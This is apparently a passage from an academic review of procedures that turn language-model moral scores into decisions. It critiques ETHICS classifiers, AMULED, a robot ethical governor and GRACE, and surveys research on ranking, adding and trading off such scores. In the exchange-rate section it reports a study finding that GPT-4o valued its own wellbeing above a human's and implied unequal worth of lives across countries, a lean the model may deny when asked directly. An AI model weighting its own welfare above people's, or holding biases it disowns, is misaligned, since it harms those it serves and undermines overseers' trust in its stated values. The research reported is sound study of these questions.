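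The scores came from three copies of DeBERTa-v3, each trained on a different part of ETHICS, a dataset of short moral descriptions labelled by crowdworkers. The utilitarian model returned a number for well-being, although its training labels concerned only the person in the sentence, not everyone affected. The deontology model returned the probability that an act is permissible. The virtue model chose the most likely of 695 character traits for the act and returned a sentiment dictionary's rating of how positive that word is. The three theories got equal credence because a survey had found that philosophers split about evenly between them.

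On short everyday cases from another part of ETHICS, the combined procedure agreed with ordinary moral judgement 82.3 per cent of the time. The separate models scored 76.5 (utilitarianism), 71.5 (deontology) and 77.1 per cent (virtue). The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about moral uncertainty, because three unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would reach about 84.5 per cent by majority vote if they made their mistakes independently. Takeshita and colleagues did not test a plain vote or average. They also wanted theories partly because common sense can be wrong, so agreement with common sense is an awkward measure of success. The test included no controversial cases.

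Three doctoral students in philosophy also looked at 20 pairs of acts and could judge 16 of them. They agreed with the combined ranking on 14 and with Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, on 13, which is too small a difference to suggest that either is better. All three said that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two said that neither would help anyone else, because neither gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected the separate scores for each theory to serve as a kind of explanation, but accepted that they did not.

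### AMULED: moral theories as sensors

Dubey and colleagues borrow their decision procedure from engineering, where machines combine readings from sensors that may disagree. In their system, AMULED, five groups of moral theories take the place of the sensors. The procedure has six steps.

1. The scoring model reads a description of the situation five times. Each time, the prompt tells it to put all its credence in one cluster of theories: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice. It reasons in writing and then divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions.
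2. For each pair of clusters, the procedure computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, H((p + q)/2) - H(p)/2 - H(q)/2. Here p and q are the two sets of beliefs and H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly a belief is spread. The divergence is zero if the clusters agree exactly.
3. Each cluster gets a weight that falls as its average divergence from the others rises. A second factor gives more weight to clusters whose beliefs are more spread out.
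4. The procedure averages the five sets of beliefs using these weights.
5. It combines this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, which multiplies the beliefs that two sources give to the same action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.
6. The final belief in an action becomes a reward for taking it while the agent trains. A penalty discourages the agent from straying too far from what it had already learned about its main task.

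Step 5 combines five copies of the same average, which is equivalent to raising each belief to the fifth power and rescaling. This keeps the actions in the same order but turns a modest lead into near certainty. For example, average beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

Each cluster has the same total belief to distribute, so none can dominate by assigning enormous stakes. The fixed total also means that a cluster's distribution can't reflect enormous stakes when they are real.

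Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two toy environments, with GPT-4o-mini as the main scoring model. In the first, a robot crosses an 8 by 8 grid to fetch milk. The grid also contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the robot calms a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by moving onto its square. In the second, a car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic, which it does by driving through their positions.

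In the milk task, AMULED beat an agent trained on simulated human feedback, but a simple hand-written reward (plus 1 for a crying baby, minus 1 for a sleeping one) worked best. In the driving task, a hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue led to many rescues but too many collisions and lane changes. AMULED balanced these goals better and rescued more women than the agent trained on simulated feedback, though it crashed more often than an agent trained only to avoid collisions. The simulated feedback came from programs that followed ethical rules, so neither result compares AMULED with the judgement of actual people.

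They also replaced the combining step with a majority vote, the maximum belief for each action, or the plain mean. AMULED's method did best on most of the ethical goals, but not on limiting lane changes. Taking the maximum gave results similar to AMULED's in the milk task, and with voting the agent rescued a similar number of women in the driving task. The tests covered only two small environments, so they are weak evidence that the more elaborate method is worth using.

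One failure occurred before the combining step. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would go against its moral aims, then recommended moving right anyway because the milk was in that direction. Moving up would have brought the robot just as close without waking anyone. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning and report that GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. The procedure receives only the beliefs, so the model's sound argument against waking the baby had no effect on the reward. Using five clusters offers little protection against such errors, because the same model represents all of them and may make the same mistake each time.

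AMULED's rule shapes the agent during training, so AMULED is also not a wrapper in the usual sense. After training, the agent acts on what it has learned, and nobody can trace a particular move back to five sets of beliefs. Dubey and colleagues recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks, with human oversight.

### Zadeh's example and the lone dissenter

The averaging in AMULED guards against a flaw in Dempster's rule that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. In his example, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 per cent sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, even though both think it very unlikely.

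| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Product | Dempster's rule | Averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4999 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.4999 |
| Tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 |

Multiplication eliminates any diagnosis to which either doctor gave zero. Only the tumour remains, and rescaling turns its product of 0.0001 into complete certainty, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

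AMULED's procedure would first average the two opinions, giving 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. Combining that average with itself reduces the tumour to 0.02 per cent. The weights in step 3 have no effect here, because the doctors are equally confident and equally far from each other, so the averaging alone removes the absurd result.

The weights matter when one source disagrees with several others. Suppose four clusters give an action a belief of 0.7 and the deontological cluster gives it 0.1, with the remainder going to the only alternative. The plain mean is 0.58. AMULED's formula cuts the deontological cluster's weight from 20 per cent to under 5, which raises the weighted average to about 0.67. The repeated combination then raises it to about 0.97, so a serious moral objection has almost no effect on the reward.

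This makes sense for sensors, since a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But disagreement with four other theories doesn't make a moral theory likely to be wrong, and part of the reason for using several theories was that one might account for something the others leave out.

Zadeh's result is also less absurd in ethics than in medicine. If zero means "forbidden" and 0.01 means "permitted, but far from ideal", multiplication selects the only option that neither theory forbids, and a cautious person might well choose it. Averaging removes this veto, because favourable values from four clusters can offset a zero.

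A parliament is another way to protect minority views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine one in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the credence in it, and recommend whatever that parliament would decide. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Even a small group of delegates can then win, so larger groups have a reason to offer it concessions. In an automated parliament, language models would play the delegates, drafting proposals and amending one another's. This could produce compromises that were not among the original options, which no averaging formula can do. But if the designers then pick the winner by adding up the delegates' scores, they again need a common unit.

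### A constraint on a risk score

A designer can also enforce rights as moral constraints. An ethical governor does this by checking each action a machine proposes and blocking those that break the constraints. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold et al., 2026) traces the idea to Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, which held back or altered lethal actions that broke the laws of war. Winfield and colleagues later proposed a "consequence engine" that simulates the outcome of each action before allowing it.

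A recent governor for robot arms replaces those explicit checks with a score. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained the small language model DistilBERT to classify descriptions of actions as acceptable or not, using everyday cases from ETHICS. The governor computes

risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 - m) + 0.2 × V,

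where p is the probability that the action is unsafe, m is the larger of the two class probabilities, and V is their variance. If the risk reaches a fixed threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task.

The two extra terms are meant to account for the model's uncertainty. With only two classes, though, both depend entirely on p, and the total rises steadily from 0.1 when p is 0 to 0.7 when p is 1 (taking V as the sample variance). Any threshold on the risk score would therefore block the same actions as some threshold on p alone.

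The classifier was right in about 73 per cent of the validation cases. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions (about 33 per cent) and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (about 22 per cent). The governor therefore missed a larger share of bad actions than it blocked of good ones, although the paper describes it as a conservative safety filter, which would err mostly by blocking too much. During training, the classifier's error on new cases grew while its error on the training cases shrank, a sign that it was memorising examples. It also reads only a description of the task, so "Move the box to the left" gets the same score whether or not someone is standing there.

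This kind of constraint still has advantages. It runs quickly, it can be applied to any action that someone can describe, and nobody has to write down every rule in advance. An operator who wants more caution can lower the threshold. A better classifier would also remove many of the errors, and DistilBERT is tiny by the standards of 2026. But better accuracy would not supply a reason for the decision. A risk score of 0.62 doesn't identify whose right is at stake, so a person who disagrees with the decision has little to argue against. A governor that judges one action at a time can also allow many small breaches to accumulate, which is why Batzorig and colleagues propose keeping a running total.

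### Permissions derived from reasons

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose GRACE, a system for AI agents in general that works out what is permitted without weighing numbers. Its "moral module" holds rules of the form "if this fact is true, that is a reason to act in this way", and an order of priority for when the rules conflict. From the facts of the case, the module derives the permitted types of action. The agent can choose among these in any way, and a separate guard checks the chosen action before the agent carries it out.

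Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes, with wishes taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and they haven't expressed a wish, so the only type of action the rules permit is protecting the information, and the therapist does nothing.

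A human adviser then objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy, the only rule that had applied in the case. Because the adviser gave a reason, the correction also covers later cases with other patients and places. Lowering a threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 would not have given the system such specific guidance.

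Next, a patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with the duty to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. GRACE permits both actions and leaves the choice to the agent, which might estimate how serious the danger is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. The hardest case therefore goes back to the opaque weighing that the moral module was supposed to replace. The designers could add another priority, but a ranking doesn't account for how serious the harm is unless someone writes a finer rule. Once reporting harm outranks privacy, a foreseeable minor injury justifies disclosing a patient's location just as much as a threat to life does.

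GRACE also retains learned components to establish facts, such as whether a message expresses a wish, whether a piece of information is private and whether harm is "sufficiently" foreseeable. It may be unclear whether a patient who writes "I'm going to the park, I'm so tired of all this" triggers the duty to report. If a language model puts the chance of self-harm at 40 per cent, the rule still requires a yes or no, so someone has to set a threshold. A similar problem arises when the guard has to predict an action's consequences. A formal proof that the module follows its rules would not show that it had interpreted the message correctly.

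The number in GRACE at least concerns a definite question, unlike the council's rights score for the unsafe building. With rules like GRACE's, the council might forbid removing a resident who has refused to leave, except when the building is in immediate danger of collapse. A language model might misread a letter and miss a refusal, but the resident could correct the mistake by pointing to the letter. The council would have to decide in advance which exceptions to allow, and some cases would fit none of them.

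So far the argument for GRACE rests on its design. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but they have not yet evaluated the full system. They plan to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it obeys the rules in new situations, and whether human advisers can correct it as they do in the therapist example.

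## Whether the scores can be ranked, added and traded off

GRACE derives permissions from rules, but most of the other procedures do arithmetic on the scores. The council's rule for its unsafe building multiplies the probability of an injury by its severity and subtracts the product from the welfare gain. A scoring model will produce numbers whether or not its judgements justify this arithmetic.

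### What each kind of scale allows

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since they don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an interval scale, the differences between scores are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the amount.

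Picking the option with the highest score on one dimension requires only that the scores rank the options. A constraint that sets a threshold of 0.70 for respect for rights requires little more than that 0.70 represent the same degree of respect in every case.

A weighted sum depends on more than the order of the scores. The scoring model gave plan A a welfare gain of 70 and plan B 62, and A won with a total of 62 to B's 59. If the welfare scores are only ordinal, 64 and 62 would describe the plans equally well, because A still scores higher. But A's total would then be 56, and B would win.

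The severity score also needs a true zero. Suppose the model had scored severity from 100 to 200, giving the two injuries 180 and 160 instead of 80 and 60. The difference between them is the same, but the expected losses become 18 and 8, the totals become 52 and 54, and B wins again. The council's formula counts no loss when nobody is hurt, which is correct only if a severity of zero means no injury. Finally, a point of severity has to matter as much as a point of welfare, and asking for both scores out of 100 doesn't ensure that.

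Scores fitted to pairwise choices have a different weakness, because the gap between two options' scores depends on how reliably the model prefers one to the other. A model may judge that losing two fingers is worse than losing one just as reliably as it judges that a massacre is worse than a murder. Those answers alone don't show which difference in badness is larger.

### Whether moral judgements form an order

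Some sets of judgements don't produce a consistent ranking. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, its judgements violate transitivity, and no assignment of numbers can reproduce them.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for such circles by showing each model two wrongs at a time and asking which was morally worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the main kinds of moral concern: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The most severe group included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty).

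The researchers used six groups of seven wrongs, in decreasing order of severity. Each group yields 21 pairs, and they presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question.

A model that leans 60 to 40 towards one answer has not plainly ranked the two wrongs, so the researchers applied three standards:

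- The weak utility model requires a single ranking of the seven wrongs that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 0.9.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings. It asks whether the model could be drawing one ranking at random for each answer, each ranking being transitive in itself.

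| Sets passed, out of 12 | Weak (0.5) | Strict (0.9) | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Passing 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance, since only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice over 21 pairs are transitive, or about one in 400. But the weak test is lenient, since a model can pass it by choosing the favored option in every pair with a probability of only 0.51. Only GPT-5.2 often ranked the wrongs decisively.

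The rankings also depended on which wrong came first in each pair. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the circular judgements that prevented a ranking. This count includes both small and large changes. In the most severe group, GPT-5.2 only reversed authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking. In the fourth group, Grok moved the violation of physical care (a woman swerving to run over a squirrel) from worst of the seven to second from last.

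Several of the other rankings also nearly reversed. A tendency to favour whichever situation comes first could cause this. If every pair followed the order of one master list, a model that always answered "1" would reproduce that list as a perfectly transitive ranking, and swapping the order within each pair would reverse it. Some of the 36 sets may therefore have passed because of the order in which the wrongs were presented.

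Other researchers have found models' choices to be much more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 1 per cent of the triples they sampled from the largest models' choices were circular. The choices Zhou and Ackerman collected from seven newer models also passed their transitivity checks.

These results conflict less than they seem. A set of seven wrongs contains 35 triples and fails the weak test if any of them is circular. If 1 per cent of triples were circular, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of sets would fail. Wasson and colleagues found that 40 per cent did. In both of the sets that GPT-5.2 failed, the only circular triple was authority, emotional care and loyalty.

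The studies also used different kinds of options. *Utility Engineering* used outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and options so far apart are easy to rank. Wasson and colleagues used groups of seven wrongs of roughly similar severity. A council that has already discarded its bad plans faces a choice more like the one in Wasson and colleagues' study.

The researchers ran all five models with reasoning switched off because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities at all. Reasoning might make the rankings more consistent, and a designer would probably let a scoring model reason before it judged a serious case.

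### How averaging produced a tidy ranking

Wasson and colleagues then pooled the data, as many evaluations of moral judgement do. For each pair of principles, they averaged the 12 probabilities from the six severity groups and two presentation orders. Only Llama 4 still had circles. The other four models now passed both the weak test and the test that allows several rankings, and they all ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad.

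For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking does not appear in any of the 12 sets used to compute it. The paper's text reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its results table shows GPT-5.2's averaged ranking in the fourth severity group, in both presentation orders.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares cruelty, cheating and disloyalty in two sets of cases. The table gives the probability that the model judges one of the three worse than another.

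| | Cruelty worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Cruelty worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.60 |

In set 1, cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than cruelty. Set 2 is circular in the opposite direction. Averaging the two sets gives a value above 0.5 in all three columns, because the probability further from 0.5 outweighs the other. The averages rank cruelty as worst, then cheating, then disloyalty, an order the model followed in neither set.

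On the test that allows several rankings, averaging can turn failures into a pass but can't turn a collection of passes into a failure, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. On the weak test, averaging can also turn passes into a failure, and the paper gives an example in which two orderly sets average to a circular one.

Averaging over the two presentation orders is easy to defend, because position has no moral relevance and averaging cancels out a bias towards the first situation. Averaging over severity groups is harder to defend, because it pools trapping cats with hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, and people have to decide particular cases, not an average of them. The published averages combine both steps, so they don't show how orderly the scores in each group would be with the position bias removed.

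It is also unclear what the averaged ranking measures. The people who originally rated these wrongs judged the violation of physical care more severe than the violation of loyalty in all six groups, so the models may have ranked the wrongs by severity without ranking the principles.

The decision procedure receives only the scores for a single case, produced with the options in whatever order the prompt lists them. A designer who checks the scoring model on pooled results may therefore conclude that it has a stable moral hierarchy, even if the scores for single cases don't show one.

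### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Bentham's calculus, SafetyAnalyst and the council's rule all score the parts of a situation separately and add the scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether models' judgements of a whole situation follow from their judgements of its parts. They studied judgements of people's conduct, so applying the results to choices between policies requires a further inference.

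They first asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which of two people was morally better, given one thing each had done. They used these choices to compute an Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) for each of 229 acts. Then they asked the same question about people described by two acts each, and computed ratings for 160 such profiles. If the models simply added, a profile's rating would depend only on the sum of its acts' ratings.

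That sum explained 73 per cent of the variation in the profiles' ratings, ranging from 56 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 per cent for Qwen3.5-Flash. This is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because almost any rule under which every act counts would predict the ratings well. A better test compares profiles with equal sums.

The researchers graded acts from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. In their rubric, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, returning a lost wallet is a minor one, and punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong. They compared profiles that combined an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with profiles of two minor virtues. The two groups had nearly the same average sum (2,119 and 2,120 points), but every model rated the mixed profiles higher, by 35 points on average. The gap remained when the researchers matched individual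 profiles with similar sums, and when they used human grades for the acts.

The effect is modest, since a lead of 35 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons. But it would change the outcome of close cases, and a weighted sum can't reproduce it. Averaging several models wouldn't help much, because their departures from addition were correlated (0.565 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

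It is also unclear whether the models are wrong here. Risking one's life for a stranger may reveal a kind of character that two small favours don't. When Zhang and colleagues put five such comparisons to 25 people, the participants gave the models' unanimous answer in 78 of 125 choices. The study does show that a designer can get one ranking by having the model score the parts and another by having it judge the whole.

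It could not distinguish adding from averaging, because every profile had two acts and the sum was always twice the average. The distinction matters when the number of items varies. Someone with two good deeds worth 8 points each has a sum of 16 and an average of 8. A third deed worth 4 raises the sum to 20 but lowers the average to 6.7. SafetyAnalyst adds up all the effects its scoring model lists, however many there are. If models tend to average when they make overall judgements, SafetyAnalyst's totals will diverge from those judgements as the lists get longer.

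### Compressed magnitudes

Even if a model ranks losses correctly, its scores may grow far too slowly as the losses get larger. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured this by asking models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from -50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The prompts asked for the model's own reaction, but the researchers treat the answers as a record of how models convert outcomes into ratings, without assuming that models feel anything. The evidence concerns money, so applying it to ethics is an extrapolation.

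They fitted the ratings with a power law:

size of rating = β × amount^ρ

The rating is modelled as proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ, so if ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. When nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.3, a loss ten times as large gets a rating about twice as high (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

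| Exponent | Source | Effect of a tenfold loss on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest value for outcomes rated alone | × 1.02 |
| 0.30 | Example | × 2.0 |
| 0.37 | Highest value for outcomes rated alone | × 2.3 |
| 0.88 | Standard estimate for people, from their choices | × 7.6 |
| 0.98 | GPT-5 nano, outcomes rated together | × 9.5 |

A decision procedure that multiplied such ratings by probabilities would badly underrate unlikely disasters. Suppose a scoring model gives one death a severity of 40 and, with an exponent of 0.3, gives ten deaths 80. One death that is certain to happen then has an expected severity of 40, while a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths has an expected severity of 8, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The true exponent for deaths may be quite different from the one for pocket money, but a designer would need to measure it before trusting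 expected severities calculated this way.

Eight of the nine models also weighted gains more heavily than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. It rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. If welfare scores were skewed in the same way, a procedure that subtracted harms from benefits would favour action too often.

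When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, most of the compression disappeared, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The imbalance between gains and losses disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. Showing the models their own earlier ratings while they rated one outcome at a time had an intermediate effect. Marks and Vollberg ran these conditions on only two models, but rating the outcomes together also brought the ratings closer to linear when they replaced the gambles with movements in share prices.

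Putting all the options into one prompt is therefore an easy way to improve a procedure that compares them with each other, but each score then depends on the other options in the prompt. A plan might get a severity of 60 beside a mild alternative and 30 beside a terrible one, which is a problem for any rule with a fixed threshold.

The models' choices were less distorted than their ratings. When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time if it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time if it had the lower. A procedure that relies on such a model's ratings of each option in isolation could make worse decisions about money than the model would if asked to choose between the options.

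### Moral value in the wrong score

A weighted sum also assumes that each score measures one thing. In the council's rule, the welfare score should reflect how the residents fare, and the rights score should reflect how far the plan respects their claims. If a general negative judgment of a plan slightly lowers every score the model gives it, the rule counts that judgment several times.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, looked for this kind of leakage between moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences describing acts from very wrong to very good, and made versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. In people's ratings, the morality of the act and the grammar of the sentence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from -10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a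 grammar score of -3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about paying for clean water in drought-hit villages. The effect appeared in most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but not in the closed ones.

For economic value, the researchers placed an object in the background of each act, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Closed models showed leakage here too, with correlations between moral and economic ratings of 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The correlation for the open-weight Qwen3 235B was 0.53. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated whole sentences, and a donated kidney arguably has an economic value of its own. The models were also compared with retail prices, so it's unclear how far people's economic ratings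 would have been independent of their moral ratings.

The leakage ran mainly from moral judgements into the others. Bad grammar hardly affected the open-weight models' moral ratings, which stayed very close to people's (the correlation was 0.98 for Gemma 3 27B). Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations that corresponds to moral goodness. When they reversed it, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, which suggests that moral content was interfering with those judgements.

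The scores most at risk in an ethical procedure are probably those meant to be factual. Suppose a scoring model is biased against rushing residents out at night, as plan A does, and this lowers the plan's welfare score from 70 to 66. Plan A still passes the rights constraint, but its total falls to 58 and it loses to plan B by one point. It loses because of an intrusion that the council had decided was too small to count against a plan.

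### Fitting exchange rates

To trade one good off against another, a procedure needs an exchange rate between them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer the rates implied by models' choices. They wrote 500 outcomes and asked 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, which outcome in a pair they would prefer. Each model had to answer A or B. They asked most questions ten times in each order and pooled the answers.

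They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that uses a bell curve. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and larger gaps into probabilities closer to 1. An order alone would fix the utilities only up to any change that preserves the order, so the size of the gaps comes from the assumed bell curve and the frequency of each answer.

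The larger the language model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. The utilities also passed a more demanding test of whether the gaps between them are meaningful. If they are, a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of each of two outcomes should have a utility halfway between those of the outcomes. More capable models came closer to this, although the agreement was not exact. This is the best evidence in the paper that the utilities of large models form something like an interval scale.

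For exchange rates, the researchers varied the quantity of each good and fitted a curve:

U(N units of X) = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods share the same slope a, one unit of Y is worth e^((b(Y) - b(X)) / a) units of X. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. If the same model is asked directly whether it values one country's people above another's, its answer may be no.

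These rates depend exponentially on the gap between the two utility curves, so a small change in the gap can change them a lot. The fitted utilities run from about -3 to 3. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 0.36 gives a rate of two to one, and a gap of 1.15 gives ten to one. If both outcomes have a variance of 1, a gap of 0.36 corresponds to choosing one over the other 60 per cent of the time, so a slight preference can lead to the claim that one life is worth two.

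With logarithmic utility, going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 adds exactly as much utility as going from 1 to 10. A procedure that used these utilities as welfare scores would compress large numbers even more severely than a power law does.

Some of the lean may arise because the models aren't allowed to call two options equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o on a rating scale. The model appeared to favour some countries when the scale had no neutral point, but consistently rated lives from all countries as equal when one was added. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of these in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. "Depends" doesn't mean indifference, but neither answer supports a precise exchange rate.

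Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply. They found that models with no clear preference tend to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Pooling both presentation orders gives such cases a probability of 0.5, which the fit treats as indifference. This also made the utilities better at predicting new choices. The unequal rates for GPT-4o remained after this correction. Both findings could be true of the same model if it leans slightly when forced to choose and rates the lives equal when that answer is allowed. The lean would matter to someone auditing a model for hidden bias, but the explicit answer is surely the better guide for a council that needs to know how to weigh lives.

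### The same trade-offs in other contexts and in dollars

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their utilities remained stable under translation, typing errors, new option labels and long stretches of unrelated software code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The models could reason before answering. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money and the rescue of animals, and the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context.

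The overall order barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, similar to the stability found in the earlier checks. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and these changes were concentrated in areas such as human life and animal welfare. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above averting a single death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when it wrote a news article.

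Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Part of this spread must be noise, since the largest of five estimates always exceeds the smallest, and a ratio becomes unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

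These findings undermine the idea that a model has one set of exchange rates that a designer can measure once and use anywhere. The version without a task is no more authoritative than the others, and it was among the most unusual of the five. The findings don't refute the claim that large models have coherent utilities, because the correlation over outcomes that range from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar can be high even if the value assigned to a life doubles. They also leave open whether the model's own valuations changed or whether it was guessing what a reader of Reddit would expect. The shifts matter less for a council that always uses the same prompt, but its designer would still have to justify choosing that prompt.

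Money allows a stricter test because a dollar, unlike a moral point, has a fixed size. Ford and colleagues used such a test in their study of flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model's estimate is that a customer would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and at most $340 for flight Y, which costs $280. X leaves the customer $100 better off and Y $60. If someone then asks what change in Y's price would make the two equally attractive, the consistent answer is that Y must be $40 cheaper. An answer that Y could cost $15 more would contradict the first two estimates, because it implies that Y is already the better deal.

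Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, so random variation largely averaged out. The two ways of asking still gave significantly different values in 41 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for GPT-5.5 and 20 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Reversals of preference were much rarer, with the 6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 for GPT-5.5 reported earlier. The best-fitting single set of values left an error of about 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

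They also compared a direct question about two offers with a chain of questions that went through a third. The number of significant discrepancies, out of 96, ranged from 6 for Qwen to 66 for Claude Opus 4.8. Such discrepancies can occur even when a model's ranking is transitive. For example, a model might value A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. It consistently ranks A above B and B above C, but no set of prices fits all three answers.

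This study shows that scores from different kinds of question are not interchangeable, even when both are in dollars. A designer who takes welfare scores from direct ratings and severity scores from pairwise comparisons has even less reason to assume that they share a unit. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the customer wants, and people's own valuations also change with the question.

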